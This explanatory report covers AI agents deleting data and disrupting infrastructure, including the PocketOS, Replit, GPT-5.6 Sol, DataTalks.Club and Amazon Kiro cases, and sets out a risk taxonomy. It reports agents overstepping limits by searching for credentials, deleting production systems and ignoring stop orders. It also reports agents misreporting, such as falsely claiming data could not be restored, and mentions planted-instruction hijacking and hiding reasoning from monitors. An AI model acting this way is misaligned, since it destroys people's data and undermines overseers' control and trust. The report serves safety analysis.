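# Data destruction and infrastructure damage by misaligned AI agents with broad platform access

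## What would it mean for a misaligned AI agent to destroy data or damage infrastructure?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a user inside OpenAI authorised an AI agent to delete three named virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software on a shared server. The agent found no machines with those names and substituted three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code, which may have destroyed work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

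An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands and change things as well as write text. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, run servers, sort email and make purchases. Some of these agents have deleted data or interrupted services that nobody asked them to touch. The loss at OpenAI was limited to three virtual machines, but the same sequence of events would be serious if it involved a customer database or a hospital network, and agents are getting that sort of access. At the start of May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) noted that organisations are increasingly building agents into "mission-critical environments".

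### How an agent acts on a computer system

A language model by itself produces only text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as such a model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A program around the model, usually called the harness, connects these parts.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website has stopped loading. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings, such as a request to read the server's error log. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next call, and the loop continues until the model writes a final answer or something stops it. This may take dozens of calls, and no person reads them as they happen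 unless someone has set up a checkpoint.

The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the six agencies' guidance also counts memory and external data sources among an agent's parts. They matter because anything that enters the loop, including a misleading file name or a stale note from an earlier session, can change the next call.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The system checks whether the credential is valid and what it permits, but not why the request was made. Parkinson and colleagues therefore measure an agent's authority by everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential it can reach, including a forgotten token in a file on the developer's laptop. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. One common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which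 can change things, in every repository (code collection) the user can access. If the task is to summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only.

Excess permissions are hard to avoid with a general-purpose agent. It may repair code in one task and work in a different repository in the next, so a fixed set of permissions that covers all its work will exceed what any one task needs. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access needed for the current task.

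The damage an agent can do with a credential depends on which part of a platform the credential gives access to. An ordinary database user adds and changes records, while the management interface can create, change and delete whole databases, servers or accounts. People usually reach this interface through a web page with buttons and warnings, while programs use an API, a channel for requests from other software. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API at the hosting company Railway carried out any request with a valid credential, whether it came from an agent or a routine deployment script. An agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, in this way.

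PocketOS lost a production system, meaning the live system that customers or the public depend on. When such a system goes down, customers lose access and the company loses money, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation explains in its account of the case. Developers try out changes on a separate test copy, called staging, where a mistake does little harm. A test copy is only useful if it closely resembles the original, so the only visible difference may be a name or one line of configuration. Abdelwahab observes that people know what "production" means even where the interface treats both copies alike, and that an agent often does not. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that in July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part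 of the data.

### Office computers, machinery and critical infrastructure

All of these cases concern office computing in a broad sense, such as documents, code, websites and customer records. Office computing produces information, and a good copy of that information is worth as much as the original.

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A controller in a waterworks repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a set value and opens or closes a valve. A wrong command moves water or electric current, and restoring a backup can't repair a burnt-out transformer. OT equipment is often decades old, comes from specialised vendors and is at least partly separate from the office network, so an agent with full control of a utility's cloud account does not necessarily control the utility's machinery.

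Governments define critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. The US Patriot Act of 2001 defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their destruction or incapacity would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2013 presidential directive named sixteen sectors, including energy, water, transport, health care, financial services, communications and information technology. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities covers eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, banking, digital infrastructure and public administration.

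Critical infrastructure is thus a wider category than OT. A payment network or cloud provider can qualify without running any industrial equipment, and an agent could take such a service down through a management interface alone. A mailbox at a power company also belongs to a critical sector, but it doesn't control any physical equipment. Agents described as working "in critical infrastructure" may have access to either kind of system. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency and a co-publisher of the May guidance, presents the document as a guide to the risks of agents within critical infrastructure, including the defence sector. That description doesn't establish how many of those agents can reach physical equipment.

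### Four causes of the same deletion

A deleted database looks the same whatever caused the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, distinguishes four causes, paraphrased here as honest error, overreach, deliberate sabotage and hijacking.

In an honest error, the agent acts on a mistaken assumption about the system. For example, it treats a shared resource as a test resource, or another person's files as its own. Antipov's case fits this description, and so does a fault in GPT-5.6. The technology news site The Decoder reported that, in a handful of cases, the model mishandled the setting for a temporary folder and deleted the user's entire home directory. This happened with full access switched on and no sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach). OpenAI called this an honest mistake.

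Overreach means exceeding what the user authorised in order to finish the user's task. An agent may do this even when it has the facts right. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such episodes. In one, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. In another, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching for other credentials that might work.

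Most overreach by AI agents destroys nothing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's goals. For example, the agent phoned an airport when the task did not call for it, and read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Agents that overreach also sometimes fail to complete their task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) scored 6,864 test runs separately for whether the agent finished its task and whether it stayed within its authorisation. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, and in 1.5% of runs they both exceeded it and failed the task.

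Alignment researchers have long studied specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overreach, in which agents overstep clear limits, as a separate failure because it happens even where there is no score to exploit.

Deliberate sabotage is damage that a model causes as part of a plan to serve its own aim. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it evaluates every release for this. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4 and reserves the top grade for actions within a "broader misaligned plan". As of July 2026, only artificial tests of its monitoring system had triggered that grade.

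In hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or tool result, and the agent follows them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), listed hijacking among the security risks of agents when it asked the public for advice in January. Hijacking is a problem of attack and defence, included here mainly for comparison with the three causes that need no attacker.

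### Which of these is misalignment?

A misaligned agent acts against what the people responsible for the system intend. Deliberate sabotage counts as misalignment, but an honest mistake does not, because the agent was trying to do what the user wanted. Hijacking is primarily a security failure, because the agent is carrying out the attacker's intentions.

Anthropic calls a model "misaligned" only if it has a goal of its own, while OpenAI also applies the term to overreach. Grade 3 on OpenAI's scale covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists destructive action and service disruption in simulated workplaces as "misaligned outcomes", classifying cases by result regardless of motive.

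In *Rogue AI is already here*, David Krueger (2026) goes much further, arguing that three incidents end the debate over whether AI systems could turn against people. Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the AI race. In one incident, an agent bulk-deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, who had told it not to act without approval and ordered it several times to stop. The agent broke an explicit instruction, which is more serious than deleting the wrong folder by mistake. But Krueger gives no evidence of an aim behind the deletions. In another of the incidents, an agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and Krueger writes that "we have no idea why".

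On balance, the broader usage suits the subject of data loss better. OpenAI suspects that part of the rise in grade 3 behaviour from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 comes from the newer model's greater persistence. If so, overreach, unlike a slip over a folder name, reflects a general tendency to push past obstacles, which training produced and which will show up again in other tasks. The drawback of the broader usage is that readers can easily mistake a count of overreach for a count of sabotage.

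Telling the causes apart is uncertain. OpenAI does it largely by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

### The chain from access to lasting loss

Whatever the cause, a case has to pass through four links before it does lasting harm.

1. The agent has access to the system, through a credential that someone gave it or that it came across.
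2. The agent takes a destructive action.
3. Nothing blocks the action: no permission check, no program that reviews commands, no person.
4. Nobody can reverse the loss in time.

The incident with the virtual machines at OpenAI included at least the first three links. The agent could reach machines the user had not named, it ran the clean-up on them, and nothing stopped it until the user objected. It is unclear whether the fourth link was also present, because OpenAI says only that unsaved work on one machine may be lost.

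Breaking any link prevents or limits the harm. In the PocketOS case, the last link broke when Railway recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware reported. What counts as "in time" depends on the system affected. A company can often wait a day for its old invoices, but a hospital or a power grid may have only minutes.

The chain can be written as a product of probabilities, each one conditional on the links before it:

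P(lasting loss) = P(access) × P(destructive action | access) × P(no block | action) × P(no timely recovery | no block)

If every factor is given an invented value of one in ten, the overall risk is one in ten thousand. Layered safeguards can therefore keep the risk low even if none of them is very good. However, this figure can be too low, because one weakness may affect several factors at once. If the credential that opens the database also opens its backups, the last factor rises towards one and the overall risk becomes nearly ten times larger.

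The cause of the action also matters here, because an agent that makes mistakes is no more likely to make them when safeguards are down, whereas an agent intent on sabotage would look for those occasions and might remove the backups first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies a related gap in the research. Authorisation researchers assume that an agent complies with correctly placed controls, while AI safety researchers consider agents that comply only when someone is watching, and neither group states which of its guarantees the other may rely on.

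Each link in the chain raises its own questions. For access, the questions are how far owners can cut an agent's permissions before it becomes useless, and whether its credentials reach the controllers of a power station or a platform that thousands of other organisations share. For the destructive action, they are how often current models take one without being asked and whether a model would ever do so on purpose. Blocking often depends on a person who clicks "approve" and may not read each request carefully after dozens in a day. Recovery depends on which copies exist, who can delete them and how long restoration takes. Laws and contracts affect every link because they determine who must maintain each safeguard and who pays when it fails.

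## What data have AI agents already destroyed?

AI agents have deleted car rental firms' bookings, a database of business contacts, several software developers' personal folders and, according to press reports, the finished edit of a television season. In cases where the outcome is public, the owners usually recovered most of the data from a copy the agent had not destroyed. Most of what is known about these losses comes from the people who lost the data. The PocketOS case is the best documented because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts, though they disagree in places.

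### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS's software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a popular coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Crane, described what happened the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the trouble started with a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details in staging did not match what the service expected.

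The agent tried to clear the fault by deleting a volume, a block of storage that the hosting company Railway attaches to a running service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the volume with a single call to Railway's management interface, which required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

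The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they appeared to have been deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

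This incident seems to have had two of the four causes set out earlier. The agent overreached when it hunted for a token and deleted something it hadn't been asked to delete. It also made an honest error, if its later explanation is right, when it mistook the volume for a staging volume. Even if the agent had been right about the volume, the deletion would have gone beyond the task, though only a test copy would have been lost.

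The full PocketOS outage was probably shorter than the 30 hours given in many reports, though three months of records were missing for longer than that. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". In Crane's post, "30+ hours" is how long he had waited since the deletion for a firm answer from Railway on whether it could recover the data. By then he had loaded the old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps.

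Those records were recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. (Leib calls that Sunday the day after the incident, but Crane's own post and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, both date the deletion to the Friday.) Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message, dated 27 April, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". In Railway's own post, Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back up "with all their data". Crane had every reason to complain if records were still missing, so the recovery is about as well established as it can be without an outside audit.

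Crane believed the deletion had erased the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the old API endpoint the agent used also deleted the backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The data may therefore have been at less risk of permanent loss than it seemed. But the customer couldn't see or use those copies, and it took two days to reach somebody who could.

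They also disagree about the token. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning that it carries full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one limited to a single project and environment, and says that this token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious, and that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the web page but no time to undo one made by a program. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made by programs.

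Crane wrote his account during the crisis, and it shows signs of haste. He quotes a reply that Cooper sent soon after the deletion, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. The sequence of events still holds, since Railway confirms its main points, but this is a reason to treat first-day accounts of other incidents with some care, particularly where no second party has published anything.

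### Replit and the code freeze, July 2025

In the best-known earlier case, the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction that the PocketOS agent had not been given. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 he declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the software, and told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that emptied the production database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

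The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. He also complained that the agent had earlier misreported test results and filled a database with some 4,000 fictional people.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. Both measures address the same weakness, which was that the freeze existed only as text in the conversation while the agent's credential for the live database still worked.

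Instructions to stop have failed elsewhere too, most famously in the case of the Meta safety director's email inbox. Crane lists several complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user told the agent in writing not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction but kept running commands, and a Cursor employee publicly admitted that the feature meant to enforce the restriction had a critical bug. Unlike in the Replit case, a technical barrier existed but was faulty. Crane reports these cases second-hand, to support his own complaint.

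### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, July 2026

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July 2026. Within a week, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reported that the family's flagship version, Sol, had wiped their files.

On 10 July, Matt Shumer, a technology investor and start-up founder, lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory (his personal folder). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Codex in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. During a clean-up task, a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of the job) got a folder's location wrong and deleted much of the home directory before Shumer stopped it.

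According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, developer Joey Kudish reported that the model finished his task correctly, then started a clean-up he had not requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete folder location and deleted files from his home directory. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

Bruno Lemos lost a production database on 13 July. He wanted a small set of sample data for testing an application on his own machine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up. The project's settings for the test database contained the address of the live one, so the clean-up emptied the live user table and everything linked to it. The agent could not restore the data automatically. 鹭羽 (2026) adds in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had made a manual backup an hour before.

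This case is weaker evidence about the model than Shumer's, because the wrong address was already in the project and a person who ran the same tests could well have caused the same loss. A careful engineer might have checked the address first, though, and the agent evidently did not.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, gave the company's explanation, and Willison (2026) quotes the part about causes. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and most commonly found the temporary-folder fault described earlier, with full access on and no sandbox. Auto review, which checks risky actions before they run, was also off.

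The HOME setting stores the location of the user's personal folder, or home directory, and many programs rely on it. The model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder for a while. Deleting a temporary folder after use is normal, but the deletion ran on the real home directory instead.

That explanation fits Shumer's case closely and Kudish's fairly well. It doesn't cover Lemos's, which involved a database and a wrong address in the project's settings. Even if Kudish's agent chose the wrong folder by mistake, the explanation doesn't show why it began a clean-up that, he says, nobody had ordered. OpenAI had seen a related tendency before release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* cites the model's system card, where OpenAI reported that the model may look for alternatives and take destructive action instead of asking, and that instructions to be especially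 persistent make this worse.

OpenAI placed only part of the responsibility on users who had switched the protections off. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux considered the behaviour undesirable even with the protections off. He promised to revise the model's standing instructions, push for safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes him as saying that such incidents happen "extremely rarely" and that a detailed post-mortem would follow within days. He did not give the number of runs needed to judge that frequency, although OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could supply it.

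OpenAI seems to have fixed the bug in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a news briefing dated 20 August, traces the fault to a clean-up routine meant for temporary folders. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* attributes much the same account to Sottiaux. Both are brief, second-hand summaries that add little to the July explanation. It is unclear whether OpenAI published the full post-mortem, which might have shown how many users lost files and why the model started the clean-ups.

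In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student reported losing data while using GPT-5.4, an earlier model than GPT-5.6. The student had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project folder, but it began deleting the entire main drive. The student noticed only when error messages appeared for files that Windows would not let Codex delete. By then, about 700 GB had been deleted.

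### Other losses in 2026

In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described how he lost its database while moving another website to Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's agent Claude Code was operating Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Grigorev had changed computers, and the file in which Terraform records what it has already built was missing, so the tool began creating duplicates. He asked the agent to remove them. After he supplied the old record file, the agent used Terraform to tear down everything listed in it, including the live course platform. This deleted two and a half years of course records and the automatic snapshots. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored the database about a day later.

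The DataTalks.Club deletion resulted from a misunderstanding about what a file referred to, and each step looked reasonable. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) lists similar cases, including an agent that deleted an Amazon database and its snapshots, and another that responded to a warning about a database's structure by removing 87 tables. Madden classes such cases as failures of tools rather than of agents. His article appeared on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools, and his argument favours better ones. It is at least partly right about DataTalks.Club, because a tool that handles deleting duplicates and deleting everything the company runs on as the same kind of request leaves very little room for error.

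In a July case that looks similar, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Antipov concludes that unlimited permissions have harmful consequences, and in his headline the model announces the loss and takes the blame.

The Swedish television case of October 2026 may be the most expensive, but few facts are public. Landymore (2026) wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had reportedly deleted the final cut of a reality competition. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* identifies the programme as *The Challenge* and reports a postponed premiere and the loss of "hundreds of days" of production work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server, which in television may just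 mean the machine that holds the programme material. If the raw footage survived, editors can edit the season again, though this would take time and wages, so "deleted the season" may overstate the permanent loss.

More recent complaints involve newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on GitHub, lasertiger reports that GPT-6 Sol was told to restart a Linux server and damaged the software that starts and manages its services, destroyed containers (packaged programs running on it) and caused more than $10,000 in costs. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* relays a claim that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A law professor also lost files to an agent in November 2026.

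The cases with enough detail to compare are these:

| Case | Access held | Instruction given | Action taken | What failed to stop it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database of an application | Change nothing during the freeze | Emptied the database | The freeze was only a written instruction | The data, by rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, March 2026 | Control of cloud infrastructure through Terraform | Remove duplicate resources | Tore down the live platform and its snapshots | The owner let the agent run the tool itself | The database, about a day later |
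| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Routine staging task | Deleted the production volume | Written rules; no confirmation or delay at Railway | All data, according to both sides, after two days |
| Shumer, July 2026 | Home directory of a Mac | A task involving clean-up | Deleted most of the directory | He intervened by hand, too late | Nothing, according to 鹭羽 |
| Kudish, July 2026 | Home directory | A task the agent had already finished | Ran an unrequested clean-up | No check on the folder location | Files, from backups |
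| Lemos, July 2026 | Live database, through the test settings | Create sample data for local tests | Emptied the user table and linked tables | Test settings pointed to the live system | Manual backup, an hour old |
| Claude Opus 5 case, July 2026 | Unlimited permissions | Not reported | Destroyed a live database it took for a test one | Permissions allowed it | Part of the data |
| Swedish television, October 2026 | Production server | Not reported | Deleted the finished edit | No supervision, by press accounts | Nothing reported by mid-October |

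In each case with a known mechanism, the agent used access that already worked, and the only safeguards were written instructions or the agent's own understanding of what it was about to delete. The damage then depended heavily on whether a recent backup happened to exist. Lemos lost at most an hour of data because he happened to have made a backup that morning or afternoon, but Shumer apparently had no comparable backup.

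### Why a "confession" is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, the founder asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Much of the press coverage led with this reply, and Crane presents it as an admission "on the record".

A language model produces such a reply as it does any other text, by writing a fitting continuation of its input. That input includes the earlier conversation, the commands, their results and a question from an upset user. The model has no separate record of its reasons to consult. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes the related point that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what will appease them, and that apologetic wording does not show that they understand the consequences. A user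 who asks "why did you break the rules?" has also already told the model that it broke them, which is part of the answer.

The problem can be put in terms of probability. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a deletion was sabotage or error. After reading an apology, the odds become:

odds(sabotage : error, given the apology) = odds(sabotage : error) × P(apology | sabotage) / P(apology | error)

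A model that deleted the data by mistake would very likely apologise when confronted, and so would a model that deleted it on purpose and wanted to stay in use. Because an apology is about equally likely in both cases, it barely changes the odds that the deletion was deliberate.

The reply is also unreliable on simpler facts. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. In Shumer's case, 鹭羽 quotes the model as writing that it had noticed the running process in time and ended it, but according to the AI Incident Database, Shumer stopped it. In the PocketOS reply, the only rule the agent quotes about destructive commands concerns git, a program for tracking versions of code. The agent extends this rule to databases, arguing that deleting a volume is far worse than the actions listed in the rule. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent confessed to breaking a rule that,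 as quoted, did not mention deleting volumes.

Some of the agent's reply is still useful because an investigator can check it. For example, the agent wrote that it had not verified whether staging and production shared the volume, and an investigator could use its command log to confirm or refute that. Text the model wrote before the deletion is better evidence of its aim than anything it wrote afterwards, though not conclusive. Crane published the reply but not the earlier reasoning.

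An even better test would be to rebuild the situation with dummy data and run it many times. If the agent stops deleting the volume once the name clearly marks it as production, ignorance was probably the cause. If it still deletes the volume, the problem is how it weighs the task against the damage. The published evidence on Replit, PocketOS and Shumer fits error and overreach well and does not require a hidden goal. This is a judgement about the simplest explanation, and almost none of it is based on the agents' confessions.

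### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

People with an audience dominate the list. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and Shumer's first message reached 4.5 million, according to one of the reports collected by the AI Incident Database. Founders and investors who write about AI for a living have reasons to publicise a disaster, whereas a hospital or law firm would have reasons to keep quiet about one. An employee who let an agent delete a shared folder may restore it from backup and say nothing. Popular products and newly released models will also attract more reports, even if they are no more dangerous than others, so we cannot use these cases to rank Codex, Claude Code and Cursor by how dangerous they are.

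The uneventful runs are missing too. To turn incidents into a rate, one needs the number of agent runs and the share of incidents that become public:

rate = public incidents / (share made public × number of runs)

The 188 public incidents aren't enough to calculate how often agents destroy data, because the rate also depends on what share of incidents become public and how many runs agents have completed. Two sets of invented values illustrate the uncertainty. If half of all incidents become public and agents have completed ten billion runs, the rate is about 4 in 100 million. If only one in a hundred becomes public and agents have completed 100 million runs, the rate is about 2 in 10,000, or 5,000 times higher. The public incidents are compatible with both rates. They also don't show how agents compare with people, who make similar mistakes at an unknown rate. In 2017, for example, an engineer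 at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted its production database after confusing two servers.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published in 2026, reports 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. The company started with 7,246 records from incident databases, safety research, the security press and practitioners' reports. It cleaned and grouped them with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, followed by manual review, and verified 344 cases, about 5% of the records, including the 188. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for controlling agents, and the controls it recommends resemble what such products do.

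That interest doesn't make the count wrong, but the count depends on judgments about which sources to search, which records describe the same event, and what qualifies as damage. The sources also contain errors. A reviewer who relied on the OECD summary of PocketOS would record a significant data loss, while one who read Railway's post would record a full recovery. Cyera gives its total for deletions as 65 in one passage and 69 in another. The tally is good evidence that PocketOS and Replit were not isolated cases, since dozens of deletions remain even if a reader discards a good part of the list, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular company's agent is to delete something next month.

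Cyera acknowledges that the collection favours public and dramatic incidents, and expects failures to shift from obvious deletion towards hidden corruption as agents improve. Such corruption would already be badly undercounted, because it doesn't stop the business within minutes and prompt an investigation, as an empty database does. A database with a few thousand invented entries, like the one Lemkin described, still answers queries, and its owner may not find out until long after the last clean backup has expired.

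## How can one action on a computing platform cause a widespread outage?

The deletion at PocketOS harmed only that company and the car rental firms it served, because the agent's token covered only PocketOS's account. The same kind of command can do far more damage if it comes from inside the company that runs the platform, or from a supplier whose software runs on other organisations' machines. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the range of systems that one change can affect.

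### How damage spreads beyond one account

An engineer or a program can change all of a company's 5,000 cloud servers with one instruction to the platform's management interface. The instruction might be to replace every server in a named group, and the platform carries it out on the whole group. If the group name is wrong, the platform can replace thousands of servers by mistake. PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug*, an IT services firm's summary of press reports, describes a similar mistake by ordinary automation in mid-2026. A bug in Microsoft's system for handling network maintenance withdrew routes from far more devices than intended, and customers lost access to email and cloud services.

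Automatic copying also spreads damage. Platforms keep several copies of data and settings so that a broken disk or a fire in one building does not stop the service. The copies have to agree, so the platform passes every change on to all of them, often within seconds. They do not protect customers against a wrong command, because the platform copies a deletion just as it copies a new record. Software suppliers use similar channels to send updates to their customers' computers.

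Many organisations also depend on the same few services, sometimes without knowing it. A shop whose own servers are working still can't take money if its payment provider's database is down. Cloud services depend on one another in the same way. *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, by Hicks and Collins, examines how a local infrastructure fault disrupted Microsoft 365 around the world on 2 April 2026.

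### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

The closest known case involving an AI agent occurred in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources on which the system ran, and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

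Amazon published a rebuttal the next day that blamed "user error", in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one mainland China region out of the company's 39 regions (separate clusters of data centres). Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

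The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Amazon is describing Kiro's access and the newspaper's sources are describing what Kiro did with it. The role was too broad, and Kiro used it to delete a live system. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done this, but most engineers would have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and only Amazon has the records to check that.

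It is also unclear whether this was misalignment. The deletion was overreach if the engineers had asked Kiro for a small fix, but a poor decision within its authority if they had told it to repair the system by any means. Neither their instructions nor Amazon's internal review is public. AWS commits to a public review only when an event has broad and significant customer impact.

Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder finds it awkward that Amazon blamed simple user error yet added these safeguards only afterwards, but this objection seems weak, since a company that had found a fault in its access controls would also tighten them. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving a different Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that this second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson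 told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week. In the longest, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. The executive in charge wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

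Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person made the change, this is weaker evidence about agents than the Kiro case. But Amazon conceded that its systems had let the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. Better advice would have prevented this mistake, but limiting how far any mistake can spread would also reduce the damage from later ones.

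### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The largest outages were far bigger than either Amazon case and did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious programs but a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small data file describing new attack patterns to look for.

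According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the patterns had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody had noticed because earlier files and the test files accepted any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read a 21st value. The new file required a comparison in that field, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A program that checked files before release had passed this one because it was also written to expect 21 values.

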